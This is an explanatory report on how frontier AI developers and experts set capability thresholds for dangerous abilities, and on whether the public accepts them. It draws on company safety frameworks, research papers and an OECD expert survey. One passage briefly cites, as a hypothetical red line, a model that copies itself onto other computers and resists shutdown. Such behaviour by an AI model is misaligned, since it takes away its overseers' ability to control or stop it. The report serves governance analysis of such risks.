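# Public acceptance of expert-set capability thresholds for frontier AI models

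## What capability thresholds are and who sets them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The companies that build these models test them for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Many of these companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of such an ability, written down in advance, that call for action. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards, halt the work, or withhold the model from release. A company sets out its thresholds and planned responses in a published document called a safety framework.

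Staff at AI companies set most capability thresholds, with advice from scientists and officials. They seldom consult the people who would be harmed if a threshold were too high, or who would lose a useful tool if it were too low. It is hard to find out whether those people accept the thresholds, because few polls, if any, show respondents an actual threshold and ask whether they would accept it. Pollsters mostly ask related questions, such as whether powerful AI needs limits or whether people trust the companies.

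### Four kinds of threshold

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples from the many used in older industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is considered unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably for AI. The paper offers a template with letters in place of numbers, under which a model must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points.

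A compute threshold is a limit on the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on stricter duties. Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it early. But it is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

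Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm than thresholds based on training compute, and easier to check than thresholds based on the probability of catastrophe. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, such as by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets.

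Red lines are stricter than capability thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a red line by model capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of safeguards, though it notes that the term has no universally accepted definition. An example would be a ban on building any model that can copy itself onto other computers and resist shutdown, however well its developer guards it. On a strict reading, OpenAI's "Critical" level is still a capability threshold, with a very demanding safeguard attached. Development halts when a model reaches that level, but only until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

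Practitioners also use the phrase "capability threshold" in two senses. Some use it for the ability alone and treat safeguards as the response to crossing the threshold. Others use it for the ability paired with adequate safeguards, which is how Schuett and colleagues defined it for the experts in their survey, while warning that the term could confuse. If a model can help a beginner make a nerve agent, but its developer has added filters that work, the model has crossed the threshold in the first sense but may not have in the second. Two people could therefore agree that no model past the threshold should reach the market and still have quite different rules in mind. The ability-only sense is more useful for studying public opinion because it separates what a model can do from whether anyone has guarded it well enough.

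### From a feared harm to a safeguard

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold called "CBRN uplift level 1". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could do without it.

Google's staff first identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, here through an attack with such a weapon. They then work out the minimal set of abilities a model would need to play a part. A model reaches the resulting threshold when, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Since April 2026, Google has also had a lower tier for models that create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm.

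Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations", which test the model on the specific threats in those scenarios. Testers aim to give the model the extra software and computing time that a determined user might add, so that the results do not understate what it can do. The company also sets an "alert threshold" to flag that a model may reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment. Test scores, expert opinion or other information can trigger the alert. Staff then judge how close the model is to the capability threshold, consulting outside experts as needed. They may decide that safeguards are due. If they think the model is still far from the capability threshold and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead.

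A model that reaches the threshold triggers two kinds of safeguard. The first is security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has them can strip out the protections. Google recommends level "2+", which takes a baseline from RAND, an American research organisation, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google says it did not go higher because the people who would gain most from the model's help have low or medium resources and are unlikely to be able to carry out a sophisticated theft. The second kind covers how the model is used, and can include training it to refuse, monitoring accounts, verifying users and patching the tricks users find to get around refusals. The company must then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body has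 to agree before the model is released to outside users.

Google's process is less strict in parts than the word "threshold" suggests. When Google judges the remaining risk, it may consider what other public models can do. If a rival already offers the same ability with weaker protections, Google can reason that its own release adds little danger. The consequences of crossing a threshold can therefore depend on what competitors have released, even though the threshold itself stays the same. Google also acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

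The other large developers have set similar thresholds that differ in their details. OpenAI asks whether a model gives meaningful help to a "novice" with basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is concerned with help to someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier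 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its own tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model.

Deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold requires people to judge mixed evidence, unlike a speed limit, which any driver can check against a dial. Accepting a threshold therefore means accepting both its written definition and the judgement of the people who decide whether a model meets it. A survey question that presents only the definition leaves out much of what respondents would be living under.

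### Who draws the lines

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

OpenAI's framework is the clearest about who is involved. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews and approves the threat models that the thresholds come from, and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company seeks outside views, "where appropriate", from academic researchers, independent specialists, industry bodies, and the US government and its partners, but the list does not include ordinary members of the public.

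Companies can revise the policies they write. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, and the May 2026 version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In a larger change in February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, saying it could not commit to the stricter recommendations alone while competitors went ahead. Axios reported in August that OpenAI is also rewriting its framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

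In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's at 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The researchers acknowledge that nuclear-style standards may be harsh for a young field, and several companies have since revised their frameworks. The scores also reflect what companies had put in writing, which may differ from what they do. The finding still matters for public acceptance because it is difficult to agree or disagree with a limit when it is unclear where that limit lies.

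Lawmakers have mostly used training compute or company revenue instead to decide which models or firms a law covers, and relied on developers' own documents for the rest. In the EU, a provider can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework that meets certain criteria. California requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. A developer that violates its own framework there faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, so the state is enforcing thresholds that the company set, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit both sets of rules in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, but its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

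Some of those involved regard this division of labour as provisional. Koessler and colleagues hold that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and Anthropic thinks the best way to decide which safety arguments are good enough would be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Neither proposal by itself gives the public a say, but regulators can consult the public. Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators did so when they set risk thresholds in the 1980s.

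### What accepting a threshold can mean

"Acceptance" already has a meaning in this field, which differs from public acceptance. When Google makes a "risk acceptance determination", it decides that a risk is acceptable to the company. Risk managers generally use the term for the conditions under which an organisation will take on a risk. The consent of the people affected is one of several such conditions, and an organisation can accept a risk without it.

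Public acceptance is people's willingness to support a rule or live under it. Survey questions tend to mix four attitudes that are relevant to it. The example of a biology teacher who uses an AI model to prepare her lessons helps to separate them.

A poll respondent who says companies should not be free to build AI as powerful as they like may want limits in general. From her answer, we can infer very little about where she would set a limit, and nothing about whether Google's threshold for weapons uplift is stricter or laxer than the one she would choose.

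To support a particular limit, rather than limits in general, a person would have to know roughly what the threshold is and what happens when a model crosses it, including that the developer may still sell the model with safeguards. People who want strong limits could well reject such a limit as too weak.

Trust in whoever sets a threshold is also separate from support for the threshold itself. The teacher might trust university scientists and distrust technology companies, yet support a strict threshold that a company wrote or dislike one that the scientists wrote. Trust can make people more willing to accept a rule they have not studied, but a question about trust does not measure that willingness.

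Acceptance also means putting up with a threshold's results when they are unwelcome. The model might refuse the teacher's question about how a toxin acts on nerves because a safeguard is now required, or the better version she was waiting for might not come out. Survey questions about "limits" tend to obscure the fact that thresholds also permit releases, and she has to live with the risk from those too. A model below every threshold is released without the extra safeguards, and one above a threshold can be released once somebody inside the company has judged the remaining risk acceptable. If the teacher disagrees with a threshold but still regards it as rightfully binding on her, she sees it as legitimate. A rule about rare and terrible events probably needs some of that legitimacy, since no threshold will please everyone.

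### What each kind of evidence can show

Expert surveys address the thresholds most directly. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 specialists to respond to 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part. The statements covered details such as how many tiers there should be and who should verify a breach. Such a survey can show whether specialists agree on how to draw a line, but not whether others would accept the result. The researchers did not ask outright whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they concede that the questionnaire may therefore have implied that thresholds are desirable. They also ran a consultation open to the general public. Consultations can turn up arguments that a questionnaire missed, but because participants choose to respond, the results can't show how common a view is in the wider population.

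Opinion polls can represent the public if the sample is good, but their questions have to be short enough for someone who has never heard of a capability threshold. Polls therefore give decent evidence about trust and whether people want limits, but little evidence about any particular threshold. Forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between two stated policies, are a little more informative because they introduce a trade-off, though they also make people with no settled view pick a side.

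In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different wordings or different information and compare the answers. This shows what changes people's support, such as whether it falls when they are told about a drawback. However, respondents only read about the drawback and don't experience it.

In citizens' assemblies and similar exercises, residents chosen by lot hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations. In principle, they could examine a threshold, its test and its safeguards together. These exercises can show what people conclude after a few days of learning and thought, but the rest of the public has not gone through that process and may not feel bound by the decisions of a small group of strangers.

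The remaining evidence is behaviour, meaning what customers, voters and politicians do when a company reaches a threshold and then delays a model, restricts it or releases it anyway. This is the only evidence of how people respond when the trade-offs are real. It is also the hardest to interpret, because people react to the company, the price and the week's news as well as the threshold, and many of those affected may never learn that a threshold was involved.

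## How expert-set thresholds are justified, and the objections

Koessler and colleagues justify capability thresholds as a second-best tool. Ideally, a regulator or company would decide how much risk is tolerable and hold back any model that exceeded it, but AI risk estimates are still too unreliable for that. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst events are rare, and the information needed is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define a tolerable risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base most of their decisions on those thresholds, which are easier to check.

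They don't want the tolerable level of risk alone to determine the threshold. A company might keep a threshold that it finds allows more risk than it meant to tolerate, because the capability brings large benefits or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate. That flexibility is sensible while estimates are poor, but it prevents outsiders from checking a threshold by repeating the calculation.

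Risk estimates can be useful even when they are uncertain. If a company measures different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can notice that it is accepting ten times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Writing down a limit in advance also makes it harder to accept whatever risk the finished model carries. To estimate risk, companies must also consider likelihood. Koessler and colleagues believe companies mostly ask whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and neglect how probable that is, which can make thresholds too strict where attackers are few or society has other defences.

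In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) start from the same lack of good estimates but lean toward caution. They consider a beginner who learns from a model how a weapon works but cannot get the materials. Reliable estimates might show that the danger is close to zero and therefore tolerable, but since none exist, Raman and colleagues would set the threshold low. For models whose weights a developer plans to publish, and so can never recall, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one, so better tests alone would not settle it.

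Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally define the tolerable risk, because a company earns the revenue from releasing a model while most of the possible harm falls on outsiders. Regulators, they write, have "more legitimacy and better incentives" to choose a limit that suits society. They argue this briefly, mainly from incentives, and do not explain why a regulator's limit should bind someone who disagrees with it or someone in another country. The question of other countries matters because, as they point out, a model sold worldwide could cause harm anywhere.

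### Ways to fix a tolerable risk

One method is to look at the risks people already take. The American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed this in a 1969 paper that compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. British safety officials later looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal.

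The method infers acceptance from behaviour without asking anyone. People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. Driving is also a poor guide to AI, because drivers benefit from the journey and can choose not to make it, while nobody chooses to be the victim of an attack that a stranger planned with a chatbot. Starr's own findings imply that a limit for AI misuse should be at the strict end.

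A second method is expert judgement, in which specialists decide what is safe enough from their training and from good practice in their field. Koessler and colleagues do not list it among the main ways of setting a tolerable risk, but it has a long history in engineering and medicine. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues examined it in *Acceptable Risk* (1981), alongside formal analysis and methods that rely on past risk levels. They concluded that every method involved value judgements and that none was adequate alone. They also argued that people accept options, each with its own drawbacks, benefits and alternatives, rather than risks in isolation. By that reasoning, someone cannot sensibly accept or reject an AI threshold without knowing what would happen under a stricter or a looser one.

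Regulators can also copy limits from other industries, and according to Koessler and colleagues most appear to have done so. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from one in a million in British rules on transporting dangerous substances to one in 100 billion in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Dutch nuclear rules require an accident that is ten times as deadly to be a hundred times less likely. An AI regulator who copied a limit would have to choose among these, and the people who had grown used to the original limit would be a different public facing a different danger.

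The remaining method is cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators estimated aviation's benefit to society per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need this kind of analysis because no other industry offers comparable benefits. But revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific advance, and a total doesn't show whether the people who benefit are also the ones who bear the harm.

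Many industries combine two limits with the rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which comes from a British law of 1974. Above the upper limit, the activity may not go ahead, however much it would cost to make it safer. Below the lower limit, the operator doesn't have to reduce the risk further. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. An AI developer in this middle zone would have to add a cheap filter that blocked many dangerous requests, but would probably not have to ban every biology student from the model to remove a tiny remaining risk. Critics call the rule vague and say it can lead to excessive caution and stifle innovation. It gives the public assurance that a company can't just meet the upper limit and stop there, but somebody still has to decide which costs are disproportionate.

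### A worked example

Koessler and colleagues describe three steps from a tolerable risk to a capability threshold: define the risk, map the ways a model could lead to the harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. They do not put numbers on the whole chain. The numbers below are invented and only show how the steps fit together.

Suppose a country's parliament decides that frontier models, taken together, may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If five developers share that risk equally, each developer's model may add at most a 1 in 50,000 chance per year.

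Analysts then estimate that two groups of beginners a year will seriously attempt such an attack, and that each has a one in four chance of using this developer's model. That makes an average of half an attempt a year with the model's help. To succeed, a group has to complete the laboratory work and then do everything else, including producing enough of the agent, avoiding the police and releasing it effectively. The analysts put the chance of a group managing everything else at 1 in 1,000. For simplicity, they assume that the model helps only with the laboratory work.

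The largest tolerable rise in the beginners' success rate in the laboratory is therefore:

(1/10,000 × 1/5) ÷ (2 × 1/4 × 1/1,000) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

Because the estimates are uncertain, the regulator halves the result. The capability threshold now requires extra safeguards if, in a controlled trial with a harmless stand-in, beginners using the model without safeguards succeed at least 2 percentage points more often than beginners with only the internet. A model that raises their success rate by 20 points has crossed the threshold, and its safeguards would have to block nine-tenths of that help.

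| Input | Invented value | Fact or value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | An attack killing more than 1,000 people | Value judgement |
| Tolerable added chance, all developers | 1 in 10,000 per year | Value judgement |
| One developer's share | One-fifth | Value judgement about fairness |
| Attempts by beginners | 2 per year | Fact, poorly known |
| Chance that a group uses this model | 1 in 4 | Fact, partly a forecast |
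| Chance that everything else succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | Fact, poorly known |
| Safety margin | Half | Value judgement about caution |
| Rise in laboratory success with the model | 20 points | Fact, measurable in a trial |

Only the last of these can be tested directly, and testing it is expensive. If 2% of beginners succeed without the model, a trial would need more than 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point rise. If parliament had copied the British limit of one in a million for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the threshold would fall to 0.02 percentage points. That is far too small for any practical trial to detect, so a developer that wanted to respect the limit would have to rely on something other than a measured rise in success.

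The poorly known facts affect the threshold as much as the value judgements do. If experts estimate 20 attempts a year instead of two, the threshold becomes ten times stricter, just as it would if parliament had set the tolerable risk at 1 in 100,000. The people who supply the estimates therefore have as much influence over the threshold as those who set the tolerable risk, but they are much less visible.

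### How far to defer to experts

The case for deferring to experts is strongest for the factual inputs. Most people have no way to estimate how many groups are planning an attack, and the officials who can estimate this will not publish all they know. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, gives similar reasons for not having assemblies diagnose technical incidents: time is often short, the work needs specialist knowledge, and sharing the details could create new dangers.

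Expert knowledge does not show whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm is tolerable. A virologist knows more than a biology teacher about how a disease spreads, but has no better claim to say how much danger faster medical research justifies. Koessler and colleagues accept that a tolerable risk depends on contested judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Raman and colleagues add that people may tolerate different amounts of risk depending on whether they count lives lost or lasting damage to the quality of life. They also note that a rich country might be able to withstand damage to its infrastructure that would be catastrophic in a poor one.

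Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these choices. Each time a company releases a model, it accepts some risk on other people's behalf, whether or not it writes down how much. An explicit limit at least gives critics something to dispute. This is a good reason to state the limit openly, but it doesn't show that experts should choose it.

A more promising reply is to let the public decide how much risk is tolerable and have experts turn that into thresholds. Xiyue, a blogger writing about AI governance in general, proposes asking a citizens' assembly what a society values and how much risk it will accept, while leaving technical diagnosis to specialists. The assembly could also set limits on emergency powers in advance, so that officials could act quickly within them, and later review whether institutions had followed its decisions. Xiyue doesn't discuss capability thresholds,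 and nobody has tested the scheme on one.

Raman and colleagues divide the work differently for slow-building harms to society. Researchers and civil society would assess how severe the harms are, regulators would set the acceptable level, and developers would keep their models below it. They also want thresholds to result from deliberation among many parties, including the communities most at risk. Koessler and colleagues would likewise leave the limit to regulators, who could consult the public.

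The worked example shows where such a division would be hard to maintain. Parliament chose the tolerable risk, but translating it into a threshold required more value judgements. The regulator chose a safety margin, and somebody decided that five developers should have equal shares. An assembly could agree on 1 in 10,000 and later find that the experts had turned it into a much looser threshold than its members expected. To prevent this, the experts would need to publish as many of their estimates as security allowed and return the remaining value judgements to the people who set the limit. The later review that Xiyue proposes would also help if the reviewers could see the estimates. Fischhoff's argument about options suggests that ordinary people might also find it easier to choose between two complete policies than to pick a yearly probability.

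### Developers' conflicts of interest

Developers now do most of the translating, and they profit from models they can release without costly safeguards. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that the uncertainty leaves them plenty of room to do so. In the worked example, halving the estimates of both the number of attempts and the chance that everything else succeeds would quadruple the permitted rise, from 4 points to 16. A developer could make both changes even though each looks reasonable on its own.

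Stelling and colleagues describe choices in the published frameworks that raise the same worry. Meta, like Google, takes rivals' models into account, since its threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's levels on cybersecurity tests. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, but unless it explains the change, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting the threshold or avoiding an inconvenient one.

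Some measures could limit the problem without removing developers from the process, which would be difficult because they know their models best. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outside assessors each estimate only a single step, such as acquiring the weapon or releasing it. Regulators could check the company's figures or make their own. Raman and colleagues would require the developer to prove that its model is safe, instead of waiting for others to find a fault. All of these measures depend on regulators who can follow the argument, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that governments would have to build that capacity.

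Moving decisions from companies to experts would not by itself make the decision-makers disinterested, because independent experts are not always easy to find in such a small field. One of the three researchers behind the Koessler paper has a spouse who holds equity in a frontier AI company. SaferAI, which carried out the framework evaluation, had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third in the ranking. Both papers disclose these ties, and neither tie shows that the work is biased.

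### Harms that thresholds leave out

Company thresholds mostly concern catastrophes that a more capable model might cause. A model that helps a bank discriminate against thousands of loan applicants may cross none of these thresholds. Raman and colleagues warn that a narrow focus on advanced and "at times futuristic" abilities takes effort away from tackling present hazards and lets the industry avoid responsibility for slower damage to society.

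Their own definition of intolerable risk is much wider. It covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, inequality, economic loss, and unwelcome changes to a society's values and norms. The cause can be deliberate misuse, a system failure or a chain of smaller events. The first draft of their paper, from November 2024, covered only malicious use of dangerous capabilities. They broadened it after workshops and written comments, and the final version includes discrimination and socioeconomic disruption alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

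One answer to this objection is that legislators can still pass a law against discriminatory lending software when a weapons threshold is in place. The objection counts against thresholds themselves, rather than against relying on them alone, only if supporters of thresholds are drawing money or political attention away from such laws. That is an empirical claim, and Raman and colleagues argue for it mainly from the contents of company frameworks. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to begin with harms that are easy to count, such as deaths, but warn against neglecting discrimination and disinformation just because these are harder to measure.

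Widening the thresholds to cover harms in hiring or lending is difficult because these harms depend heavily on who uses a model and how. There may be no level of ability at which they become intolerable. Raman and colleagues accept that some of these risks may call for limits on particular uses rather than a halt to development. Those limits would be ordinary product rules, which capability thresholds could not replace. Choosing which harms deserve a threshold is also a value judgement, and someone refused a loan by a faulty system might well choose differently from a specialist in biological weapons.

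### Whether developers consulted the public

Stelling and colleagues checked whether the twelve published frameworks described any outside input into how much risk the company would tolerate. A company could earn points by consulting the public or by seeking available guidance from regulators. Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere all scored 0%.

Google DeepMind scored 10%, a mark the researchers give when a company barely acknowledges a point, for referring to "relevant high-quality research" and to information shared through industry forums. Neither involves asking the public. All twelve companies also scored 0% on explaining why their risk tolerance differed from the norms in other industries. None had expressed its tolerance as a probability of a specified amount of harm, the starting point of the derivation above.

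A company could have held a consultation and described it outside its framework. Anthropic's score is also for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten. The consultation criterion makes up less than 1% of the overall score when the researchers' weights are multiplied out, so a company that ran an excellent consultation would have barely improved its ranking. The result concerns how companies set their thresholds, and people who were never consulted might still accept them, as they accept many safety standards they had no part in writing.

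### The superintelligence statement

Some scientists and campaigners want to give the public a veto. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, launched a public statement in October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has gathered more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

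Development could go ahead only if scientists agreed that a superintelligent system would be safe and the public consented, so the public could refuse even if scientists agreed. This differs from the proposal in which the public sets a tolerable risk at the start and experts apply it. Here the public would decide whether to consent at the end, when it could hear what the scientists had concluded. Development would remain forbidden in the meantime. However, the public has no say in where the threshold lies, because the organisers had already set it at superintelligence.

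The statement's terms are loose for such an important rule. The signatories don't say how anyone would measure public buy-in, how strong it would have to be, or whether one country's public could decide for the rest. The capability threshold is also unclear. The statement's introduction refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "most" such tasks, a level that a model could reach much sooner.

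Prominent signatories also stress different parts of the statement. In the press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls for the public to have "a much stronger say" in decisions about the future. Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, describes the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. A convincing safety case might be enough under his description, but the statement's wording also requires the public to agree.

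The signatures are closer to evidence of acceptance than a general wish for regulation is, because the signatories endorse a specific line. But as with an open consultation, the number of people who take part doesn't measure how common the view is. The line is also far above the thresholds in company frameworks, so the signatures aren't evidence for or against public acceptance of those thresholds.

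thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a newsletter post by one of the signatories, reports a dispute over whether the demand could work. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any concrete version would be less pleasant to sign than the statement itself. He did not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe", and he worried about the powers a global enforcer would need. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice.

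A reader of the post asked whether any technology, from the printing press to the mobile phone, had ever met the two conditions. A strict demand for buy-in might have blocked many inventions that most people now value. Supporters can answer that several AI developers have warned that their own products might cause human extinction, a warning the makers of the printing press did not give.

Even the condition about scientific consensus requires a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable. thezvi doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and thinks developers could only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scientists might then agree on the size of the remaining risk but disagree about whether it was low enough to call the system safe.

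## What experts and consultation respondents say about setting thresholds

The most detailed evidence on how specialists would set thresholds comes from a survey that Schuett and colleagues ran in September and October 2024. They worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of the 166 people who took part, 116 finished the survey. People from academia, government, business and civil society each made up between a fifth and just over a quarter of the sample. Three in ten respondents lived in the United States and another three in ten in Britain or France.

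Respondents rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), with 0 for "neither agree nor disagree". An average of +1 could mean that everyone chose "somewhat agree", or that 75% strongly agreed and 25% strongly disagreed. The standard deviation, which measures how far the answers spread around the average, would be 0 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. The highest standard deviation that Schuett and colleagues report is 0.97, so no statement split the experts that sharply.

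Small differences between averages mean little. Schuett and colleagues describe an average of +0.50 as agreement and +0.48 as neither agreement nor disagreement, but the survey is too small to support that distinction. Every question was optional, and between 112 and 161 people answered each one.

### Who should decide

| Question | Option | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | Panels of stakeholders | +1.08 |
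| | Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| | Governments alone | -0.42 |
| | Companies alone now, governments later | -1.03 |
| | Companies alone | -1.43 |
| Who should give input? | Academic and research institutions | +1.43 |
| | Civil society organisations | +1.28 |
| | Intergovernmental organisations | +1.19 |
| | AI companies | +1.12 |
| | People most affected by the risks | +1.04 |
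| | The public | +0.66 |

The experts rejected company control more firmly than anything else in the survey. Company staff set most thresholds today, so the current arrangement is close to the one the experts like least. They also opposed letting governments decide alone, but less strongly.

The only arrangement the experts supported was a panel that might include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. The statement left open how members would be chosen, who would make the final decision, and what would happen if the panel disagreed, so two experts could have agreed with it while picturing quite different bodies. A panel that could include all these groups is also easier to support than any single decision-maker.

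All six sources of input had positive average ratings, but the public came last, below the AI companies. In written comments, some respondents cautioned that ordinary people, including those most at risk, often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That worry applies more to the factual estimates than to the choice of a tolerable risk. The survey asked about input into thresholds as a whole, so experts who wanted the public to choose the tolerable risk and specialists to handle the tests could not say so in a rating. Some members of an OECD expert group drew a similar distinction when they discussed the early results that November, describing the tolerable level of risk as a normative matter and the actual level as something to assess empirically, according to the meeting summary (OECD, 2025).

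It is also unclear how respondents distinguished "the public" from the people most affected. Schuett and colleagues associate the affected group with historically marginalised communities, which makes sense for a harm such as discrimination, but a pandemic caused by an engineered virus would affect nearly everyone.

### How to justify and check a threshold

The experts agreed that a threshold should rest on explicit arguments (+1.42), but they were less sure which arguments. For capability thresholds, they preferred threat models (+1.05), which describe how an AI model could contribute to harm. They gave weaker support to studies of how much a model improves human performance (+0.61) and to deriving the threshold from a tolerable level of risk (+0.54), the approach in the worked example above.

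They gave similar, lukewarm support to setting the tolerable risk itself by expert opinion (+0.63), limits from other industries (+0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (+0.59). They were neutral about inferring it from the risks people accept in everyday life (-0.02). They also agreed that limits from other industries might not suit AI (+0.82).

None of the nine statements about justification proposed asking the public directly how much risk it would tolerate, though the statement about expert opinion proposed asking experts this. The survey therefore can't show whether specialists would accept a limit set through a representative poll or a citizens' assembly.

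The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (+1.56, the highest average in the survey). They preferred accredited third parties to do this (+1.28) over state bodies (+0.89) and the companies themselves (+0.79). They were close to neutral about auditors who might or might not be accredited (+0.46). They also wanted governments to be able to enforce whatever a threshold requires (+1.46).

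Current practice still falls short of these wishes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies' thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for a third party to check whether a model has crossed one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop of specialists, describes existing definitions as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. But the experts in the survey only moderately supported the statement that thresholds should be at least partly quantitative. Their average response was +0.62, and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed.

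Conflicts of interest were almost as prominent as verification. The experts agreed that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set (+1.54) and that companies may downplay risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit (+1.44). They still wanted companies to give input and, to a lesser extent, to assess their own models. These answers are compatible if the experts mainly object to companies acting without outside checks.

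### When a model crosses a threshold

The experts agreed that a company whose model exceeds a capability threshold should add safeguards (average score +1.23) and notify its board (+1.20), an independent public body (+1.16) and the government (+1.04). They agreed less strongly that companies should make it public when a model exceeds any threshold (+0.81). This matters for public acceptance because people outside the company can hardly accept or contest a decision they never hear about.

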